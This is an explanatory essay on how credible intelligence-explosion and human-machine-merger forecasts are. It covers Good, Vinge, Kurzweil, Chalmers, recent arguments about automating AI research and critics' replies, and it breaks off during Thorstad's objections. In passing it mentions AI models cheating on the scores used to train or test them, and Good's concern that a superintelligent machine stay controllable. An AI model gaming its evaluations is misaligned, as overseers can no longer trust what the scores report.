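# How credible are predictions of an intelligence explosion and human-machine merger, and how has the public responded?

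## What is predicted, and where the predictions came from

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Human-machine merger is the joining of human minds or bodies with machines, whether through brain implants, nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) or copying the brain into software. Writers have long predicted the two together, often calling them the technological singularity, the supposed point after which machine-driven change is too fast or too strange to predict. But they are separate predictions, and most of the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

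### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician Irving John Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He started from the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and he guessed that it would run on "vast artificial neural circuitry". Writers today mostly say "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

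Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), including Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also quoted it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but ended the quotation just before the proviso.

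An ultraintelligent machine could, almost by definition, design a better one, but this does not guarantee the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor ten points better on some scale, that successor designs one five points better, and the gains keep halving. The machines would go on improving forever but never gain more than twenty points in all. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. Economists make the same criticism of Good. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some other input holds the process up.

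Vinge named the idea and put dates on it. In a paper for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

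Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with the people using them, might do the same. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on its steady improvement over the preceding decades. He suspected that "intelligence amplification", his term for extending people with networks and interfaces, would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. On his account, then, people could merge with machines before an intelligence explosion, and the merger could set it off.

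The word "singularity" was already in use in the 1950s, when the mathematician Stan Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, while Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He called a mind like ours running a million times faster "weakly" superhuman, and one that differed from ours in kind "strongly" superhuman. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would ever add up to a human insight.

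Kurzweil popularised the idea. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life after the line between human and machine thought has blurred. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the Singularity as a period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil calls it the culmination of the merger of biological thinking with technology, and says that afterwards there will be no distinction between human and machine. He expects the nonbiological part of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the biological part by the end of the century. He predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, a date the Los Angeles Times reported in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

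His case rests on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology, like biological evolution before it, advances exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. This is a much broader feedback loop than Good's. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (A rate that doubles every ten years gives closer to 15,000, but the order of magnitude is right.) He thinks people miss this because they expect progress to continue at its recent pace. In his parable, the owner of a lake sees lily pads covering less than one percent of it, thinks there is no danger, and goes on holiday. The pads double every few days, and after seven doublings they cover the whole lake. Psychologists call the underlying error exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate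 quantities that grow by a constant percentage.

Kurzweil is right that computer hardware improved exponentially for decades, but his claim that progress in general follows the same pattern is less well supported. He plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on logarithmic axes, and the gaps between them shrink along a fairly straight line. To answer the charge that he hand-picked the milestones, he combines fifteen different lists. But modern compilers drew up all fifteen from roughly the same point in history, and people tend to know and value recent events more than remote ones, which would produce much the same pattern.

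### What "AI improving AI" means in practice

Good could not say what designing a better machine would involve, but today we can be fairly specific. A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers run a program that repeatedly shows the model data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can now take three months or more. Developers often then train the model further by having it attempt problems, in mathematics or coding for example, and learn from whether its attempts succeed.

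Training a model at full scale is slow and expensive, so researchers first test ideas in smaller experiments. They change the data, the algorithm or the code, see what helps, and extrapolate to the larger model. All of this uses compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems. A company may have plenty of compute for running finished models but too little for experiments.

AI progress can come from more and better chips, or from better use of existing chips, which is called software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure software efficiency by how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Most of the current argument is about software efficiency because, as Chan and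 colleagues explain, a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware depends on factories and construction that take years.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. An AI system writes the code for an experiment, runs it, reads the result and suggests the next one. Developers build what it finds into the next model, which does the same work better. The program does not need to rewrite itself while it runs, though some researchers study that. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish systems that improve their performance within a fixed method from systems that improve their own ability to improve, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly done the latter. They ask whether a model can keep improving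 without outside help. A model at a research company gets plenty of outside help from tests, fresh data and human staff, so the paper does not settle whether AI can keep improving there.

The strength of the loop depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more automated researchers on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because the number of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. It slows if r is below 1 and continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1.

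### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, use "intelligence explosion" to mean that years of advances are compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists, use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up through the feedback loop alone, without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute.

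The economists' definition is mathematical. Suppose software efficiency, A, rises at a speed proportional to A raised to some power k, with all outside inputs held fixed. When k is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls toward zero as A rises. When k equals 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the percentage growth rate increases as A rises, and if k stays above 1, A becomes infinite in the equation on a definite date. No physical system does that, and even Kurzweil, who explains the word "singularity" with the curve 1/x, says that his own growth rates stay finite.

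An economist who finds an intelligence explosion unlikely and a policy researcher who finds one plausible may expect the same events, because they define the term differently. Suppose automation made AI research ten times faster for two years, and then the easy discoveries ran out. The world would have had twenty years of advances in two, which is an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term but not as the economists do. Or suppose the loop alone raised the growth rate by 1% of its value each year. That is self-sustaining acceleration, but hardly anyone would notice it for decades.

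### Four claims, not one

The prediction contains at least four claims: that a feedback loop exists, that the loop is strong enough to accelerate progress, that this will happen soon, and that humans will merge with the resulting machines. People tend to accept or reject all of them at once.

Computer chips show that a feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to cause runaway progress by itself. Engineers design new chips with tools that run on the previous ones, so there is certainly a loop, but steady progress in semiconductors, as Cunningham and colleagues note, has required ever more research effort. Timing is a separate question. Someone might believe that the loop will be powerful once AI does all of the research, but that full automation is fifty years away.

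Merger is the easiest of the four predictions to separate from the others. A brain-computer interface, a device that records from or stimulates the brain and links it to a computer, could become common even if AI advances slowly. Whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as it does, is a problem in neuroscience as much as in computing. An intelligence explosion could also happen entirely in data centres while human brains stayed as they are. Kurzweil links merger to an intelligence explosion because he expects accelerating technology to make merging possible, but that is an additional claim that needs its own support.

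| | Is there a loop? | Is it strong enough? | When? | Merger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | "Unquestionably" | Probably before the end of the twentieth century | Not part of the argument |
| Vinge | Yes | Yes | 2005 to 2030 | One possible route |
| Kurzweil | Yes, in all technology | Yes | 2045 | The core of the prediction |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | Possibly, on preliminary evidence | Possibly within a few years | Not part of the argument |
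| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Apparently not yet, though strengthening | Near future not ruled out | Not part of the argument |

The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, leaves open whether an intelligence explosion will occur, but he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years even if it only keeps improving at its present pace.

### What would make such a prediction credible

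Good supplied a mechanism for an intelligence explosion but very little else. The mechanism makes his forecast more than a trend line, but it doesn't show when the explosion would happen. Estimating a date requires evidence of how strongly AI currently speeds up AI research, and until recently nobody had any. Cunningham and colleagues have made a first attempt to provide it. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, they calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since the launch of AI coding agents is 9 percent and has lately been rising. This gives both sides a specific number to debate, but the inputs are weak (they include reports of how much AI speeds up engineers), and the researchers call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

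The record of past forecasts also matters, because a mechanism that sounds convincing in every decade does little to show when an intelligence explosion would happen. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. The period Vinge predicted has not ended, and Kurzweil's two dates are still in the future.

Finally, there has to be some way for the prediction to fail. Vinge took this more seriously than most of his successors. He wrote that if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. There would be some very powerful machines but no runaway improvement. His signs that a singularity was coming are less useful, because automation reaching higher-level jobs and ideas spreading faster would fit ordinary progress equally well. Kurzweil's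 prediction of 20,000 years of progress is even less useful, since no one has a way to measure such progress. His 2029 date can be tested, provided everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as human-level intelligence.

The current version of the explosion claim is easier to check than any of these, at least in principle. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems contribute, how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, and how they divide spending among human staff, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders could use those figures to look for the predicted effect. If AI took over all the research at a leading company and software efficiency rose no faster than before, the claim that the loop is strong enough to cause an explosion would be wrong, at least for that kind of AI.

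## The case for an intelligence explosion soon

Good argued in a couple of sentences that the first ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) split the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His version explains why an explosion might happen, but the reasons for expecting one soon are newer and come mostly from people who have watched AI systems take over parts of AI research.

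### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one far more intelligent still. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. The timing is loose, since "before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A reviewer who heard an early version of the argument took this to cover anything that might get in the way, and complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines all three terms and limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest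 or a deliberate ban. The philosopher Prinz (2013) thought disaster was the most serious problem for the argument, because human life may end long before anyone builds such machines. If diminishing returns are steep enough, they make the third premise false rather than acting as a defeater in this sense.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too.

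The second premise requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can improve to create greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because parents create human-level intelligence without learning how to create anything smarter. Brain emulation supports the first premise but gives little support to the second, because an emulated brain would be only as intelligent as the original. In a talk that The New Atlantis reported, Chalmers considered simulated evolution the most plausible extendible method. Developers have since found another. They get better models by training the same kind of system with more compute and better data, which makes the second premise easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

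The argument depends most on its third premise. To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers needs each increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10% more capable than its human designers, and each machine can build a successor 10% more capable than itself. After 25 rounds, the machines are more than ten times as capable as the original designers. If the gains shrink each time, the total increase may stay small. Chalmers recognised that critics could best resist the argument at this premise.

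### Millions of automated researchers

Chan and colleagues published the current version of the argument in September 2026. Two of the 22 authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

In Chan and colleagues' description of the feedback loop, better AI systems add to the effective number of researchers, who then build better AI systems. AI systems as good as human experts would be enough to start this loop if a company could run a very large number of them, whereas Chalmers's third premise requires a machine more intelligent than any human.

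Chan and colleagues estimate that number by dividing the tokens a company's computers can generate in a day by the tokens that represent one researcher's daily work. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. This gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

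The estimate depends on an expert-level AI system costing about as much to run as today's systems. It also leaves no compute for paying customers, who use the same kind. The 500,000 tokens a model produced in a day may be far fewer than a day of expert research requires. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, reported that models outperformed people on RE-Bench for the first two hours and then fell behind.

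The argument can hold even if this estimate is far off. If expert work took a thousand times as many tokens, the same compute would still support 20,000 automated researchers. In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball gave lower figures than the original estimate in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He expected each leading company's effective workforce to reach tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Even that would be an enormous change. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, another of the 22 authors, told Transformer that the people behind today's biggest AI innovations might number only in the double digits.

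It is less clear what a million copies of one AI researcher would achieve. They might duplicate each other's work, or run out of things to do in parallel. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. This is a good reason to think that research labour matters, but a tenfold increase might still help less than a tenfold cut would hurt, because companies presumably put their best people on their best ideas first.

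The number of automated researchers could also grow without new chips. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A company could run a hundred times as many automated researchers for the same money after a little over two years at the slower rate, or about eight months at the faster one. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, so the same growth would take longer with software improvements alone.

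Chan and colleagues expect software to advance before hardware, partly because improving software doesn't require new factories and AI systems are already getting good at the work involved. AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff do it. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its rivals. Chan and colleagues therefore think AI research may well be automated before most other work, with AI systems doing most of it, and possibly all of it, within a few years.

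If that happens, and if returns to research effort stay as high as the available estimates suggest, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But they claim only that an explosion is possible. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they say an explosion could be prevented by diminishing returns, scarce compute, tasks that resist automation, or slow processes such as long training runs. They are also unsure how to measure the size of the AI workforce as models improve. A more efficient model gives a company more researchers and a more capable model gives it better ones, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given improvement in quality is worth. It may be that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, in which case the simple calculation undervalues more capable models and overvalues huge numbers of merely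 competent ones.

### The argument from checkable answers

A workforce of millions is useful only if the workers are good at research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the most direct argument that they soon will be. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He changed his mind largely because of mathematics.

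When a computer can check the answers, developers can give a model thousands of rounds of practice without a person judging each attempt. In 2023, as Patel tells it, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve barely any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open research problems. OpenAI then announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

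Programming followed a similar path. In 2025 Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering tasks on their own. About a year later, according to Chan and colleagues, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. Erdil also said that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder than automating simple programming, which may still be true.

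Patel argues that developers can check AI research in the same way, by measuring whether a new training recipe produces a better model. In a passage that Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, Patel adds that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed and never go home, so each automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a human one. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours instead of 40 gives 42, which is close enough.)

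The philosopher Toby Ord objects to inferring too much from AI's progress in mathematics. He agrees that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI research depends less on these abilities than mathematics does. He argues that mathematicians want understanding, so they value the invention of group theory more than the answer to any one puzzle, while AI companies want a recipe that works, even if no one understands why. Patel thinks working through thousands of minor conjectures would add little to mathematics, but the equivalent in AI research would be very valuable.

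This reply is strong where progress comes from many small improvements, but weaker where it comes from an occasional large one. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many people already knew about attention, its main ingredient. Patel concludes that a tireless system able to connect ideas from neighbouring fields would make such discoveries sooner. But the delay could equally mean that the hard part was seeing which combination to try, since many clever people had the ingredients for those two years and did not combine them.

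Another critic, Cindy Wu, wrote that someone has to define a score before anyone can improve it, and that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat on. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), answers that good scores already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is what the first and largest stage of training tries to improve. They can also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or count the open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements on one narrow test often carry over to others. The inventors of the transformer, for example, wanted better translation, and their design turned out to be good at generating images.

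Wu's objection also applies to training data, where Patel has some evidence of his own. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and better generation of artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in law or medicine. This helps Patel's case, but the comparison covers only the first stage of training and doesn't show that anyone can devise a reliable score for, say, good legal judgement.

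Checking an idea in AI research can also be much slower than checking a proof. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, but a thousand full-scale training runs of three months each would take 250 years if done one after another. An automated researcher would have to practise on small models instead, and what works on a small model may fail on a large one. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how far small experiments can stand in for large ones.

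Even a quick and accurate test can mislead when an idea is new. Patel made this point himself in March 2026, in his introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system but kept the orbits circular, and his predictions were less accurate than those of the old Earth-centred model. His theory survived, Patel wrote, through judgement that nobody can describe well enough to train into a machine. A company that always chose the recipe with the best current score would reject a theory like his. Patel's later argument therefore works only if such ideas are rare in AI research or prove themselves much faster than they did in astronomy.

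AI researchers call this judgement "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas deserve an experiment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), describes it as the limit that people now discuss most. On this account, humans are still needed because they have better ideas, and if that changes, the rest of the automation follows. Taste may be partly trainable, since every finished experiment shows whether somebody's guess was right. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Choosing between existing ideas is easier than thinking of a new one, however. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

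### Clark's inference from public evidence

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar view in May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, he estimated a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train its own successor with no human involved, a conclusion he said he reached reluctantly. Anthropic stands to gain if people believe this, but Clark argued from published results rather than the company's private data, so outsiders can check his reasoning.

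He asked readers to look at the overall trend across tests of different parts of an AI researcher's job. He acknowledged that all the tests have flaws, and no single one persuaded him.

| Test | What the AI system has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the output | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
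| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Make the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models through further training | Not given | 25–28%, against 51% for human teams (April 2026) |

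A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code in Anthropic's task run four times faster, so a 52-fold gain is far more than a researcher would ordinarily achieve in a day. But speed is very easy to measure. Clark likewise said that AI systems are improving at writing kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations efficiently on a chip, but that this work suits them unusually well because a computer can check the result. PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do, and the best systems scored about half as well as the human teams on it.

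Clark concluded from this that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He was less sure about research, which he considered mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make part of it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas such as the transformer come only occasionally. He therefore thought an uncreative AI system could still advance the field, though more slowly than a creative one.

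Clark found modest signs of creativity. Mathematicians had used a Google system on about 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought mildly interesting. Clark also noted that people still cite Move 37, a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, and he took the lack of a more impressive example ten years later as a weak sign against machine creativity. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came after his essay and are far stronger. They address some of his doubt about whether AI can solve hard problems, but not Ord's doubt about whether it can find new problems worth solving.

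Clark's 60% is a probability of full automation, not of an intelligence explosion, which would also require high enough returns to research effort. He gave only 30% for automation by the end of 2027, because he thinks AI research needs some unorthodox ideas that AI systems had not yet produced in a major way. He said that if no AI system can train its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency and that humans will have to invent something new to overcome it.

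## The case against an intelligence explosion soon

Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion say that AI isn't improving itself in any sense that matters. Others accept that there is a feedback loop but think it is too weak to cause an explosion. Still others expect even very capable AI to change society slowly, whatever happens inside the companies that build it. Results from 2025 and 2026 have seriously weakened the first claim, but have weakened the other two much less.

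### Is AI improving itself at all?

El Louadi (2025) gave the bluntest denial in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counting "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described sixty years earlier. Experiments aimed at self-improvement had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers had come up with every major design advance from 2023 to 2025. He reasoned that if AI were automating its own progress, each improvement should cost less than the last, but companies were spending more.

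His figures on cost are weak evidence that the returns on research are falling. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, regardless of the returns on research.

His claim that AI wasn't contributing also looks less plausible now. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently made about two years' worth of progress in one year, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons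 to be cautious about the 80% figure, but weaker reasons to think that AI contributes nothing, given how much of the companies' code it now writes.

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. At present, it refers to a company in which AI does a growing share of the work. El Louadi's narrower claim, that no AI system has kept improving itself autonomously and without limit, is still true.

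### Learning from its own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a more careful objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that training a model on text it wrote itself is not a way to improve it. A new model trained to reproduce an old model's output will be a copy if the training works perfectly, and if it works imperfectly, the new model will be different but nothing in the procedure makes it better.

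A model trained only on an older model's output may well be worse than the older model. If the older model mentions a rare fact in one of every thousand passages on average, a sample of a thousand passages has about a 37% chance of omitting it. A successor trained only on a sample that omits the fact could not recover it. Researchers call the gradual loss of such information "model collapse".

Outside data can prevent this, and surprisingly little may be enough. In the simplest mathematical case, each generation mixes in some share of outside data, and the original error shrinks by that share. If the shares are a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, 1% of the error remains after 99 generations, and it continues to shrink toward zero. If the shares fall faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half the error remains permanently. The revised paper therefore rejects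 the stronger claim that the share of outside data must never fall below some fixed minimum.

Zenil and colleagues say their thesis is narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. A system can improve if it can test which changes are better against something other than its own output, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measured result. It could do this without human involvement, and AI companies already rely on such checks in both training and research. The objection is therefore sound against a closed loop of self-training, but Chan and colleagues and Patel have a different loop in mind. It does show that the difficulty will lie in finding out which ideas are good. Progress increasingly depends on this because models can now generate ideas very easily.

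The paper's experiments instead test whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that favours patterns a short computer program could produce. Zenil and colleagues gave 26 models sequences of digits and compared them with a simple predictor that counts how often each digit has appeared. A model that approximated Solomonoff induction in the sense they tested could fall at most 3.32 bits behind this predictor. After 24 digits, even the best model was 4.5 bits behind, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. However, the largest model had only 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and human researchers aren't ideal predictors either.

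### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

*The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, makes the best-known argument that the loop is weak. Chollet saw a brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He thought that believers instead picture intelligence as a property of the brain, which a machine could increase by redesigning its own. In his view, improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

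He observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional power over the world. Someone equally gifted 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few hard problems to learn from. He argued that most of what people call human intelligence is in tools, writing and institutions, so building AI takes a civilisation. A single AI system, like a single person, could not build an AI more intelligent than itself.

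Chollet then looked at self-improving loops that already exist. Robots help to make better robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. None of these has exploded, he argued, because other parts of the system hold them back. The number of scientists and their funding have grown enormously, but by his measure scientific progress has stayed roughly linear. In the AI Podcast interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but added that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

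Eliezer Yudkowsky answered François Chollet line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is true, but it gives equal weight to worlds unlike ours, in which the past is no guide to the future.

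In a world with patterns, some learners are more general than others. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a simple rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rule doesn't assume that the coin favours either side, yet it soon predicts any biased coin well and loses little accuracy on a fair one. A person is more general still, and will notice if heads and tails alternate.

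Yudkowsky answered the argument from civilisation by pointing to AlphaGo Zero. No human could work out Go strategy alone and then beat the champions, who draw on centuries of other people's games. The program did it in three days by playing against itself. Human performance is therefore a poor guide to what machines can do, though Go is a nearly ideal case for a machine because a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear.

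Yudkowsky also mentioned a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, defeated thousands of people who were coordinating their moves online. The result supports his view that one better mind can beat many ordinary ones, but it counts against the argument by Chan and colleagues, which relies on very large numbers of researchers. Yudkowsky attributed the crowd's defeat to the slowness of human speech. If he is right, AI systems might cooperate much better than the crowd did, but that needs testing.

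Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less about bottlenecks than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster would speed up progress perhaps fifty times, because they would still have to wait for experiments. He rejected Chollet's claim that self-improving systems grow only linearly or along an S-shaped curve, since the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck so far. That example fairly refutes the general claim, but steady exponential growth isn't an explosion. Yudkowsky also broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looks linear, which he blamed on bureaucracy.

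Chollet has since made a related argument, which the blogger Alex Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet says intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper limit, so increasing it is like making a ball rounder, with little left to gain beyond some point. There may well be such a limit, but whether an explosion is possible depends on how far below it humans are, which the comparison with a ball doesn't show.

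Chollet's point about bottlenecks has held up much better than his point about specialisation. His essay described the AI of 2017 as "hyper specialized", able to play Go or label pictures, which is no longer true of the leading systems. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have verified it. Models of the same general type write most of their makers' software. But a mathematician working with an AI system that has absorbed centuries of other people's mathematics is the kind of collective intelligence Chollet described.

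### Thorstad's five objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. He disputes that they would then keep getting more intelligent, faster and faster, until they were as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Ordinary exponential growth may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In philosopher Nick Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014), the same increase takes less than 18 months. Fast growth also tends to stop. In a famous 1960 model, world population reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by the end of the century.

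Thorstad first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing an explosion is possible isn't enough. This is a good reason not to be confident that one is coming. The argument is weaker against Chan and colleagues, who say only that an explosion is possible and dangerous enough to prepare for. There is also more evidence now than there was in 2024.

Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy ideas would already have been found.

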